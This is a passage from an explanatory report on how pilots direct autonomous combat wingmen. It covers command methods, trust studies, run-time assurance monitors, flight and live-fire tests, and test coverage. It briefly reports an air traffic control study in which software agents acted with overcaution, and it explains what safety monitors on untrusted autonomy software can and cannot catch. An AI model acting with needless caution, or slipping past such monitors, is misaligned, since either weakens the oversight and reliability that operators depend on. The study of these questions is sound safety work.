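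The pilot could also set a goal and some limits, such as "protect my fighter, but stay west of the coast". The software can then respond to the turn without a new order. The Tactical Battle Manager (TBM) takes direction this way and adopts a commanded goal at once.

In the last two methods, the software proposes a plan, such as sending two aircraft north and keeping two near the fighter. It either waits for the pilot's approval or, if the pilot has a veto instead, starts the plan after a set time, here 10 seconds, unless the pilot objects.

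| Method | What the pilot must know | Pilot's time for the first order | Pilot's time after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Each aircraft's position and the threats to it | 32 seconds | Up to 32 seconds |
| Plays | What each play does and when it fits | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, after noticing the turn |
| Goals and limits | How the software will interpret them | 15 seconds | None, if the goal still fits |
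| Approval | Whether the proposal is sound | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Veto | Whether the proposal is sound | At most 10 seconds | At most 10 seconds |

Approval and veto differ most when the pilot is too busy to answer. Suppose the software makes 100 proposals, 10 of them bad, and the pilot has time to check 70 percent of each kind and always judges correctly. If proposals need approval, 27 good ones lapse and no bad ones go ahead. If they go ahead unless vetoed, all 90 good ones do, but so do 3 bad ones. Approval is better only if one bad action does more harm than missing nine good ones. That is probably true of firing at an unidentified aircraft but not of changing formation, so a team might use both methods for different decisions.

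The calculation assumes that the pilot reads each proposal before approving it. A pilot who approves 70 percent of the proposals without reading them lets 7 bad ones through, which is more than get through under the veto.

### What operators have used in flight

In the first F-22 trial of this kind, in October 2025, the pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20, a General Atomics drone that stands in for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). A General Atomics vice president has admitted that it is hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. In a second trial, in February 2026, the control software ran on the F-22 itself. The pilot's orders ranged from moving waypoints, which is close to steering, to flying combat patrols and taking on simulated threats, according to AviationPros'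 *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026).

In the October 2026 F-22 test, the pilot gave broad orders to only one uncrewed jet, Anduril's YFQ-44A, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The flight therefore did not test whether one person can lead a team. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, simulated tasks or software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

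The Air Force has had an Experimental Operations Unit since 2024 to develop tactics and procedures for CCAs before they enter service. In April 2026, the unit's members ran a series of YFQ-44A sorties at Edwards Air Force Base, with no engineer or test pilot in control. They used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the taxi and take-off, and send new orders in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Air Force Times quotes an Anduril executive as saying there is "no operator with a stick and throttle" behind the scenes.

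The unit later took CCAs to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to test them in what the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* calls a realistic operational environment. The CCAs flew alongside crewed fighters there, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026).

The April sorties show that ordinary operators can run the aircraft after limited preparation. The published accounts of those sorties and of the F-22 trials give no figures for workload, mistakes or trust, so measurements of these come from research experiments.

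### How many aircraft one person can lead

It is unclear how many CCAs the Air Force expects one pilot to direct. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, cites proposals ranging from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter. The article also reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that pilots could be overwhelmed by data once the Air Force connects all its systems. Cropsey wants the pilot's decisions to be largely intuitive, however complex the equipment behind them.

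A simple formula gives an upper limit when each aircraft needs separate attention. If an aircraft can safely go *N* seconds without attention and then needs *I* seconds of it, the limit is:

maximum number of aircraft = (N + I) / I

With *N* at 60 seconds and *I* at 15, one person can handle five aircraft. If a fight cuts *N* to 15 seconds, the limit falls to two, so a ratio of aircraft to people that works on patrol may fail in combat. A pilot who spends half the time flying a fighter can handle only two aircraft when *N* is 60 seconds and one when it is 15. Plays and team goals raise the limit because one order covers several aircraft.

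Experiments on this question are hard to interpret because harder missions usually differ from easier ones in several ways. *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment in which people directed simulated drones after a tornado. In each of four 12-minute missions, they had to find survivors and deliver supplies, and some survivors died if help took longer than two minutes. The software suggested flight paths and deliveries, and each suggestion lapsed if the person did not respond within a minute.

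Performance fell significantly in the high-workload missions. These had eight drones instead of four, but also a search area almost twice as large and six no-fly zones instead of four, so the drop can't be attributed to the number of drones alone. Whether people accepted or rejected the suggestions had no effect on mission performance. Only five of the 22 people whose trust ratings the researchers analysed had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators.

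### Trusting too much and too little

Reliable software can reduce a pilot's workload only if the pilot stops checking everything it does. Undertrust means relying on software less than its performance justifies, and overtrust means relying on it more. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, link undertrust to disuse and higher workload, and overtrust to misuse, low situational awareness (a poor grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next) and poor responses when a person has to take over. For example, a pilot who has approved 20 good proposals without checking them may not know where the aircraft are when the 21st is bad.

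Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested how the quality of advice affects trust. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, flew an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs from a tablet. In each of four missions of up to 15 minutes, they had to attack air defence sites and ignore decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score for each of five contacts, and a score above 80 percent meant the software classified the contact as a real target. The researchers made some scores misleading, but participants could check the scores against readings from individual aircraft.

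Participants repeatedly rated their trust from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the advice was good or started well, and 2.37 in the two where it was bad or started badly. In the latter two, they also followed the advice less often and identified fewer contacts correctly. Their trust was therefore sensitive to the quality of the advice. Adjusting it was easier because they learned after each decision whether they had been right, information that may arrive late or not at all in combat.

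First impressions seemed to last for the rest of a mission. When the quality of the advice changed partway through, trust did not change significantly. If pilots behave the same way in combat, they will overtrust an aircraft whose sensors fail late in a mission and undertrust one whose sensors recover. The finding about trust is tentative because the paper's text and table give different orders of good and bad advice for two of the missions. With only 28 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change.

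Pilots scored higher than the other participants on a questionnaire about general willingness to trust technology (3.96 versus 3.58 out of 5). They were also about 17 years older on average, so their profession may not explain the difference.

Another danger is that one faulty aircraft could cause a pilot to distrust the whole team. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports on an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues with 13 experienced fighter pilots. In each of six scenarios, a pilot watched four simulated CCAs for errors and then chose one to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one aircraft made an error. Trust in the other three did not fall significantly, but the faulty aircraft increased the pilots' workload.

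The result is encouraging, but the test was mild. In Mator and Piper's description of the design, the faulty aircraft only lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. If a pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out. The experiment therefore tested how pilots react to a known fault, but not whether they can identify an aircraft that has chosen the wrong target without any obvious sign.

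The evidence on trust in the TBM is weaker. The Naval Research Laboratory's release says that expert pilots in early simulator studies were positive about trusting it with an aircraft under their command. Parry doesn't report how many pilots took part, what they were asked or any scores. A positive attitude also doesn't show whether the pilots trusted the TBM when it performed well and doubted it when it performed badly.

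### Measuring trust in a real cockpit

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used pilots' behaviour, as well as what they said, to gauge their trust in the software. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes ACE experiments in which software handles the dogfight while the pilot works on a mission commander's task and takes control if the software does something wrong. A pilot who trusts the software should spend more time on the commander's task and less on watching the fight.

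In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) used the same division of work in real flight. Nine pilots each managed a mission while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in staged dogfights. Across nine scenarios, the researchers recorded how often pilots switched the agent off, how much they looked up to check on it, and their mental workload. They compared these measurements with conventional trust questionnaires and concluded that they could measure potential indicators of trust during a flight.

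They had not yet worked out how to tell justified trust from overtrust or undertrust. Checking the software once a minute may be more than enough if it makes a dangerous mistake once in a thousand flights, but far too little if it makes one every ten minutes. Eye tracking shows how often a pilot checks the software, but judging whether the pilot's trust is justified also requires knowing how reliable the software is in that particular situation.

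Trust can also rise and fall during a flight. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* that models miss these changes when they treat trust as a fixed result of certain factors. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* how the US Defense Department established a centre for measuring calibrated trust in 2023.

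Results from one cockpit may not apply to a team. A pilot can feel their own aircraft begin a bad turn and take over, but an official notes in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* that an uncrewed wingman may be dozens or even hundreds of miles away. The official argues that pilots will need some live flights with these aircraft, as well as simulation, to become comfortable with them.

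### What displays and explanations change

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a study partly funded by ACE, provides the most direct evidence that a cockpit aid can help. Pilots worked on combat tasks during live manoeuvres while an autonomous agent appeared to fly the aircraft. Their performance and trust rose and their mental workload fell when they had an aid that helped them divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. The agent's control was simulated, so the pilots' trust in it was not a response to real autonomous flying. The gain in performance is the more useful result, because higher trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it.

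A display can also help people find out why software made a mistake. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers watched two software agents manage a simulated sector. The display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decisions. One controller saw that an agent was trying to prevent a fast aircraft from catching up with a slower one, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate, closing a 10-kilometre gap would take about 27 minutes. The display helped the controllers see that the agent's strange instructions came from overcaution. A similar display could show a pilot which opponent caused a wingman to retreat.

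The TBM's stored goals and discrepancies could provide the data for such a display, but a learned policy has no comparable record. Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) consider this lack of explainability a barrier to military use. In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, they adapted several explanation techniques to learned teams in simulated air combat.

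One technique in this field, reward decomposition, trains an agent to predict each part of its reward separately. In an invented case, an agent rates "attack" at 5 points and "defend" at 3, so it attacks. The breakdown might be:

| Choice | Expected from kills | Expected from position | Expected from danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | +8 | +1 | −4 | 5 |
| Defend | +1 | +3 | −1 | 3 |

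The pilot can now see that the agent factored in the danger but predicted that the kill would outweigh it. A pilot who knows that the target is a decoy can tell that the 8 points are wrong and the attack is a mistake. But the breakdown reports the agent's predictions, which may be inaccurate. A clear explanation of a bad prediction could increase overtrust, much as the misleading confidence scores could in Scielzo and Lin's experiment.

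A pilot with 10 seconds to veto a plan can't study a table, so detailed explanations are probably most useful in training and after a flight. During a fight, a pilot may be able to absorb only the current goal and the aircraft that prompted it.

In their other project, Selmonaj and colleagues connect learned agents to a simulator cockpit. They plan to collect feedback from real pilots and record how people behave with the agents. A good experiment using this setup would give some pilots explanations and others none, then compare how many bad proposals each group rejects.

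### When the link to the human fails

All five methods of direction need a working link. In the invented engagement, suppose the pilot last ordered all four aircraft to attack the northern pair, and the link fails just as the southern opponent turns towards the pilot's fighter.

The aircraft could continue with their last order, which makes sense for a brief interruption but here leaves the pilot to face the southern opponent alone. They could hold at an agreed point where the pilot would know to find them, but aircraft that circle predictably near an enemy are easy targets, and they still wouldn't be protecting the fighter. They could also return to base, which preserves the aircraft but removes them from the fight. An enemy who discovered this rule could send the whole team home by jamming its radio.

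The remaining option is for the aircraft to choose a new goal. An aircraft that uses goal reasoning could detect that the fighter is now in danger and turn back to protect it. The three fixed rules depend on guessing before take-off what will be best when the link fails.

Goal reasoning, the software's ability to change goals, is most useful when the link to the pilot is lost, because the pilot can no longer replace an outdated goal. While the link works, goal reasoning mainly saves the pilot time.

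Supervision is weakest at the same moment. If the TBM misclassifies the southern opponent's turn as a retreat, a pilot with a link can correct the error within seconds. Without a link, the error lasts until the software detects it. The only human control left is what people decided beforehand, such as the briefing's limits on where the aircraft may go and what they may attack.

In the TBM's 2017 experiment, the aircraft fought as if the link had been down throughout. The results therefore don't show how well the TBM takes over from a pilot halfway through a fight, or whether it does better than a fixed rule such as returning to base.

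Fixed rules also make the aircraft easier to predict, which a win rate wouldn't measure. If the pilot knows that every aircraft will hold for two minutes and then go home, the pilot can plan around them without contact. With goal reasoning, the pilot has to guess which goals the aircraft have chosen. As a compromise, the aircraft could continue for a short, fixed time and then choose only from a few goals settled with the pilot before the flight, such as protecting the fighter or withdrawing together.

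The veto method needs a further safeguard because it treats silence as consent. The software can't distinguish a pilot who agrees from one who never received the proposal. It could start the countdown only after the fighter's equipment confirms that the message has arrived, but this wouldn't show that the pilot had read it. For firing a weapon, where the rules may require a person's approval anyway, it is safer to treat silence as a refusal.

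By the time the link returns, the team's positions, goals and remaining weapons may all have changed. If the pilot gives an order based on outdated information, it could undo a good decision, and the TBM would not flag the problem. The aircraft should therefore report their current goals and the reasons for any changes before the pilot gives new orders, if the fight allows time.

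## Safety limits and flight tests on real aircraft

When the link to the pilot fails, only other software aboard the aircraft can stop a dangerous command from the battle manager. Engineers can't check a large tactical program or a learned policy in every situation it might encounter, so they treat it as untrusted. The battle manager may request a manoeuvre, but a separate, simpler program determines whether the aircraft can fly it safely.

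### From a request to a movement

The CCA programme separates mission autonomy software from flight autonomy software, which handles take-off, landing and following a set path, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). The mission software sends a request, such as a new heading and altitude, through an interface, and the flight software enforces limits as it carries out the request.

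Some limits are easy to state, such as a minimum altitude, a minimum distance from other aircraft, or an airspace boundary (a geofence). Limits that protect the airframe are harder because they change with speed. In a turn, the sideways acceleration is the speed multiplied by the turn rate in radians per second:

a = v × ω

An aircraft turning at 10 degrees a second experiences about 2.7 times the force of gravity at 150 metres a second, and about 5.3 times at 300 metres a second. A single limit on turn rate would therefore be too strict at low speed or too loose at high speed. David Alexander, who heads the aircraft division of General Atomics, says in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) that scaling the limits with speed "gets really complicated".

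Mission software is usually designed to stay within the limits as well. Shield AI says its Hivemind software can reroute an aircraft around no-fly zones. The flight software checks the limits again in case the mission software is wrong. According to Defense-Aerospace, the first CCA flights relied on an autopilot with several layers of keep-out logic and a geofence as the final safeguard. Mission-level teaming began only after flights with crewed chase aircraft had confirmed that the jets handled properly.

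### Run-time assurance, step by step

Checking each command against fixed limits isn't enough, because an aircraft can be inside every limit and still be past saving. If the floor is 300 metres, an aircraft diving steeply through 400 metres hasn't broken it yet but certainly will. Run-time assurance prevents this by checking, many times a second, that the aircraft still has a way out:

1. The mission software requests a manoeuvre.
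2. A monitor predicts where the aircraft would be after flying that manoeuvre for a fraction of a second.
3. From there, it simulates a backup manoeuvre that engineers prepared in advance, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
4. If the backup would stay inside every limit and end in flight that the aircraft can sustain, the monitor passes the request on.
5. Otherwise it rejects the request and flies the backup. The mission software regains control once there is enough margin.

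Let x′ be the predicted state of the aircraft after the short step, b(t, x′) the state that the backup would reach *t* seconds later, and S the set of safe states. The monitor accepts a request only if:

b(t, x′) is in S for every t ≥ 0

If the aircraft starts with a safe backup available, and every accepted request leaves one available, it always has one. The argument doesn't depend on tactics, so it holds for any mission software, however badly that software behaves.

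Take an aircraft descending at 100 metres a second towards the 300-metre floor, with invented performance figures. Its backup takes half a second to start, then reduces the rate of descent by 20 metres a second every second. The height it loses is:

100 × 0.5 + 100² / (2 × 20) = 50 + 250 = 300 metres

The backup must therefore begin at 600 metres or higher. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, it accepts a request to keep descending when the aircraft is at 615 metres, because the aircraft will be at 605 metres at the next check. It rejects the same request at 605 metres, because the aircraft would then descend to 595 metres. The backup takes over and levels the aircraft out at 305 metres.

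US F-16s have carried a system like this since 2014 to protect human pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by the last moment, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

### What the guarantee depends on

A monitor is small enough for engineers to test thoroughly, and sometimes to prove correct mathematically. But such a proof applies to a model of the aircraft. If the aircraft in the example is heavier than the monitor assumes, and can reduce its rate of descent by only 15 metres a second every second, the backup loses 383 metres instead of 300. The aircraft then ends up 78 metres below the floor, even though the monitor's logic is correct.

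Other aircraft are another source of error. If two uncrewed jets meet head-on and each monitor predicts that the other aircraft will fly straight, one jet may turn left and the other right, taking both to the same side. Teammates can avoid this by agreeing on a rule, such as always turning right. An opponent won't agree to one, so the monitor needs wider margins around hostile aircraft, which can block an attack or an escape that would have worked.

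Limits can also conflict. Diving hard is a normal response to an incoming missile, but an aircraft near its minimum altitude can't do this without going below it. Someone has to decide before the flight which limit takes priority, and for an uncrewed aircraft the answer may be different over empty desert than over a town.

The monitor can't check whether a tactic or a target is right. If the mission software requests a turn to heading 040 and an attack on contact 7, the monitor can confirm that the turn is within limits and that the route stays inside the permitted airspace. The request passes even if contact 7 is an airliner, if a teammate has already fired at it, or if the attack leaves the pilot's fighter undefended. A designer could add a list of permitted targets, but the monitor would then rely on whatever software identified contact 7. If that software misidentified an airliner as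 a permitted bomber, the request would still pass. Safety in flight and safety in the use of weapons therefore need separate safeguards, and a person's approval matters for the use of weapons.

### The crash of a YFQ-42A

The only CCA prototype known to have crashed is a YFQ-42A that came down shortly after take-off in the California desert on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to autopilot software that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software, reviewed the accident with the Air Force, and resumed flights on 21 May.

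Alexander told Trimble that the autopilot was a new design for fighter manoeuvres and had flown only about 43 times. The company's standard autopilot had flown almost 700,000 sorties, but on aircraft that fly long missions without hard turns, so that record was little help for the new design.

In the example of the heavy aircraft, a monitor that took its weight estimate from the same source as the system it was checking would have repeated the error. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the monitor its own sensors and estimates, but this requires more equipment, and the two sets of estimates will sometimes differ.

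Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversaw the programme, defended the approach in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, saying that the Air Force deliberately accepts more risk in testing to reduce risk in operations. That is reasonable for a prototype with nobody aboard, provided that testing reveals the faults. The fault in this case appeared soon after take-off, but one that occurs only when three aircraft lose their links at once could easily go undetected until combat.

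### A government-owned interface

CCA vendors must follow a government-owned standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). A briefing slide quoted by Defense One (2026) lists its purposes as avoiding dependence on one vendor, allowing rapid updates, extending to other aircraft and helping systems work together.

Five companies were working on the mission software in July 2024, but officials kept their names secret. In February 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* confirmed two: RTX Collins, paired with General Atomics on the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI, paired with Anduril on the YFQ-44A. Anduril has also built and paid for its own suite, Lattice for Mission Autonomy.

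Both competing software suites have flown on aircraft from both manufacturers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. The companies describe in detail only flights of Collins' Sidekick on the YFQ-42A and of Hivemind on the YFQ-44A and General Atomics' older MQ-20.

In February, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reported that the Air Force planned to choose between the two software vendors in 2026. In June, the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production and awarded software contracts, according to *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software* (Singsit, 2026). The service aims to have at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032.

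### What changing the software means for testing

A shared standard ensures that an aircraft can read the mission software's requests, but not that it will respond as the software's vendor expects. Suppose a vendor tunes its software on a jet that turns at 15 degrees a second, then installs it on one that turns at 10. Even if every message between the mission software and the aircraft's own software is valid, a 90-degree turn now takes nine seconds instead of six. At 300 metres a second, the aircraft flies an extra 900 metres before it completes the turn, and may cross a teammate's path.

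Run-time assurance considerably reduces the work of changing mission software. Its guarantee holds for any mission software, so engineers don't have to repeat all the safety tests of the monitor when they install a new program. Tests of tactics don't carry over in the same way, because a new program may respond differently to every opponent.

Two airframes and three software suites make six pairings, and a team of four aircraft drawn from those pairings can have 126 different compositions. Each software update creates more, so nobody will fly them all. Mixed teams deserve particular attention because racing drones often crashed when flying with partners they hadn't trained with.

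Test organisations set rules for how much testing to repeat after a software update, because some updates matter more than others. According to Defense-Aerospace, the boards that clear CCAs to fly have set hard limits on what engineers can change between sorties without repeating earlier test points. Those limits slow the rapid updates that A-GRA is meant to allow. But without them, test results from one version of the software would be weak evidence of how the version in the aircraft behaves.

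### Learned agents with a pilot aboard

Most flights by learned agents have taken place in crewed aircraft, where a safety pilot can take over. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that other software can fly it. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme first flew it in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation results.

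In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against a crewed F-16. The agents chose the manoeuvres within rules set by people, who also chose the opponent and starting positions. Safety pilots aboard could end any run. DARPA did not publish a score, but it reported that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. A stable safety layer is useful when the software above it changes this often. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

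Tests of long-range combat followed in Sweden. Saab reported three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025 in which Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E through beyond-visual-range (BVR) engagements. The last flight was against a real Gripen D. Centaur chose the manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to shoot. The Gripen E already separates flight-critical software from tactical software, so Saab could add an agent to a production fighter without rebuilding its flight-critical software.

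Centaur flew against a single aircraft, and the X-62A's latest tests also had a single target. In April 2026, an agent aboard the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Test aircraft usually rely on simulated sensor data because real data are noisy and incomplete and engineers prefer to solve one problem at a time, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. People had chosen the target beforehand, and the agent decided how to fly to an intercept position. Flying with real sensor data is a substantial step, but following one known aircraft is far easier than sorting out several unknown ones.

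DARPA is now moving to standard F-16s, using a kit that lets an agent control the jet's flight without any change to its core software (DARPA, 2026). A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. The aircraft had begun flying with an agent in control by July 2026, and DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme will use several of them to test BVR combat between groups. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who then managed AIR, acknowledged that many hard questions remain about how well combat AI performs and whether people can trust it. AIR's planned flights are the closest real counterpart to the Tactical Battle Manager's four-against-four simulations, but the first flights tested only one agent controlling one aircraft.

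### Mission software on uncrewed jets

The first CCA flights with mission software tested the connection between programs more than tactical judgement. In February 2026, Sidekick flew a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). An operator on the ground switched on the autonomy mode and made the main choices by sending commands, which the software carried out.

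Hivemind first flew on a YFQ-44A on 24 February, as Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026) reports. According to Anduril (2026), the aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of test cards, which are written instructions for individual tests. The aircraft then switched to Lattice, repeated the tests and landed. People wrote the cards and planned the switch, and the software worked out how to fly each test.

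Running two software suites on one aircraft in one flight is a good way to compare them because the airframe and weather are nearly the same for both. The second suite flies a lighter aircraft, since the first has burned some of the fuel, so a careful comparison would alternate the order. Anduril states that Hivemind performed as expected but gives no measurements for either suite.

Anduril listed weapons, flights with several aircraft and flights with crewed fighters as its next tests. In the October flight, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, and the CCA software had more freedom than in any other flight described so far, though the published accounts don't show which tactical choices it made.

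Australia's Boeing MQ-28 flew with F-35s, an F-15EX, radar aircraft and other coalition aircraft in the Valiant Shield exercise from 22 June to 1 July 2026, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* (2026). Boeing emphasised what the exercise taught about deploying and maintaining the aircraft, and the published account doesn't separate the software's decisions from its operators'.

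China's flight record is harder to assess. In 2023, the South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese experiment in which software flying a small drone took about 90 seconds to defeat another drone flown by a person on the ground. The human pilot could not feel the aircraft's movements, which may have been a handicap. In November 2025, the Chinese air force released video of a GJ-11, a large stealthy drone, flying in formation with crewed J-20 and J-16D jets, but such video can't show how much the drone's software decided. Chinese laboratories publish detailed simulation research, including the two Beijing studies of learned teams, but nothing public connects those methods to a particular aircraft.

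### Missile firings

Turkey and Australia have both destroyed real targets with missiles fired from uncrewed jets. Baykar, which makes the Kizilelma, says that in November 2025 the aircraft tracked a jet-powered target drone with its own radar and hit it with a Turkish missile. The test showed that the aircraft, radar and missile work together. It provided less evidence about tactical software, because engaging a single target drone requires almost no tactical decisions.

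The Australian test in December 2025 more closely resembled team combat. According to Boeing, an F/A-18F fighter found and tracked a target drone and shared the data with an MQ-28 and an E-7A radar aircraft. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, a crew member aboard the E-7A authorised the attack, and the MQ-28 destroyed the target with an AIM-120 missile. People chose the target and approved the shot, and the software's main contribution was flying the MQ-28 into position.

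The two American firings had no physical target. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 at a "digital target" that existed only as data (Stassis, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). An Anduril executive quoted in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile* (2026) said that Lattice received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft then fired. The test therefore did not include finding and identifying an opponent.

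Before the live-fire test, the aircraft carried inert missiles so that engineers could check its handling. The engineers then tested the data link between the aircraft and the weapon in a simulated environment to confirm that the aircraft would carry out an operator's commands precisely. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, General Dale White said that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits a pilot sets. According to the same release, only a human operator may decide to fire. These statements are consistent if the person decides whether to fire and the software handles the steps that follow.

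A YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120, also at a digital target, over the Mojave Desert in a test that the Air Force announced on 30 November (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). It was the first of these jets to fire from an internal weapons bay, which is an advance in the airframe rather than the mission software. An internal bay helps keep an aircraft's radar signature small (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

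### Emerald Flag

The next test is meant to join these steps. The Air Force plans to use both types of CCA with crewed fighters in Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida in December 2026. La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) describes a complete sequence in which the force has to find a threat, share its track, establish that it is a valid target, assign an aircraft to attack it and complete the attack with human authorisation. A pilot or another authorised operator can assign the attack to either a crewed fighter or a CCA. Under this plan people still divide the targets, though battle management software could eventually take over that job.

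Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s have already flown from Nevada to Florida, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. In September, an officer from the Experimental Operations Unit said that CCAs had not yet taken part in a real exercise with a large force. The most useful results from Emerald Flag would be how often two aircraft pursued the same target, how often the software misidentified a target, and what happened when messages were lost. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and lost communications among the conditions the Air Force still has to test.

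The Air Force may field the aircraft before they have a long record. Its operational testers observed a CCA exercise at Creech Air Force Base under a new process for gathering evidence early. Their commander said in MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* that the process can inform fielding decisions well ahead of the normal schedule. Testers get evidence from ordinary operators sooner, but they will have seen fewer situations when they advise on fielding.

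### The gap between simulation and flight

Most of the remaining evidence has to come from simulation. Before Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A, engineers ran it with simulated aircraft systems (software-in-the-loop testing) and then with real aircraft equipment connected to a simulated flight (hardware-in-the-loop testing). Both kinds of test can reveal mistakes in the code and the interface, but not errors in the simulation's assumptions.

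Small errors in a simulator can matter a lot at fighter speeds. If sensor data arrive a second later than the simulator assumed, an approaching opponent is hundreds of metres closer than the software calculates, and an agent that learned to turn away at the last safe moment will turn too late.

The published flight reports on combat aircraft don't measure how much performance is lost between simulation and real flight, so the best figures come from experiments that deliberately introduced errors into simulations. The win rate of Sun and Tan's F-16 policy was 7.5 percentage points lower on average in other aircraft types, and noise lowered the accuracy of Bhutia and colleagues' intent recogniser by up to 18 points. The true loss could be larger, because real flight also differs from simulation in ways that the designers of these experiments didn't anticipate.

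Engineers can narrow the gap by recording a flight, running the same flight in the simulator, and correcting the simulator wherever the two differ. They can also train agents on many slightly different simulated aircraft, so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact model. The first method requires recorded flights in the relevant conditions, and hardly any exist for BVR combat between teams. The performance of an opponent's radar and missiles will remain partly unknown whatever method they use.

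### How much a test record covers

Even a perfect record shows less than it seems to. If a system completes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The X-62A's 27 successful intercepts would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 10.5 percent if none of its attempts failed. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 flights would take about 30,000 flights without a failure. After a significant change to the software, engineers would have to restart the count unless they could show that the change doesn't affect the earlier results.

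The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the situations in which the system will be used. Suppose each situation has eight features, such as the number of opponents, link quality and remaining fuel, and each feature has four possible levels. That makes 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, which would take about 36 years to fly at five tests a day. Test planners can instead choose a few dozen flights that together include every pair of levels from any two features. These flights would catch a fault that appears whenever fuel is low and links are poor, but they could miss a fault that appears only when four conditions occur together.

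Simulation can run all 65,536 combinations quickly, and flight tests can then check a sample, mostly those in which the simulated team came closest to failing. This is probably the best approach available, but in combat the opponent helps choose the situation. An air force that faced the same mission software every day would have reason and opportunity to search for its weaknesses, as researchers did with Go programs.

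## Who may authorise weapons and who answers for errors

Military policy and the law of war address who may let battle management software pick a target and who answers for a mistake. The answers depend heavily on whether a person or the software selected the target. Flight tests can't settle these questions, though they can show how often the software picks the wrong target.

### The Pentagon's directive

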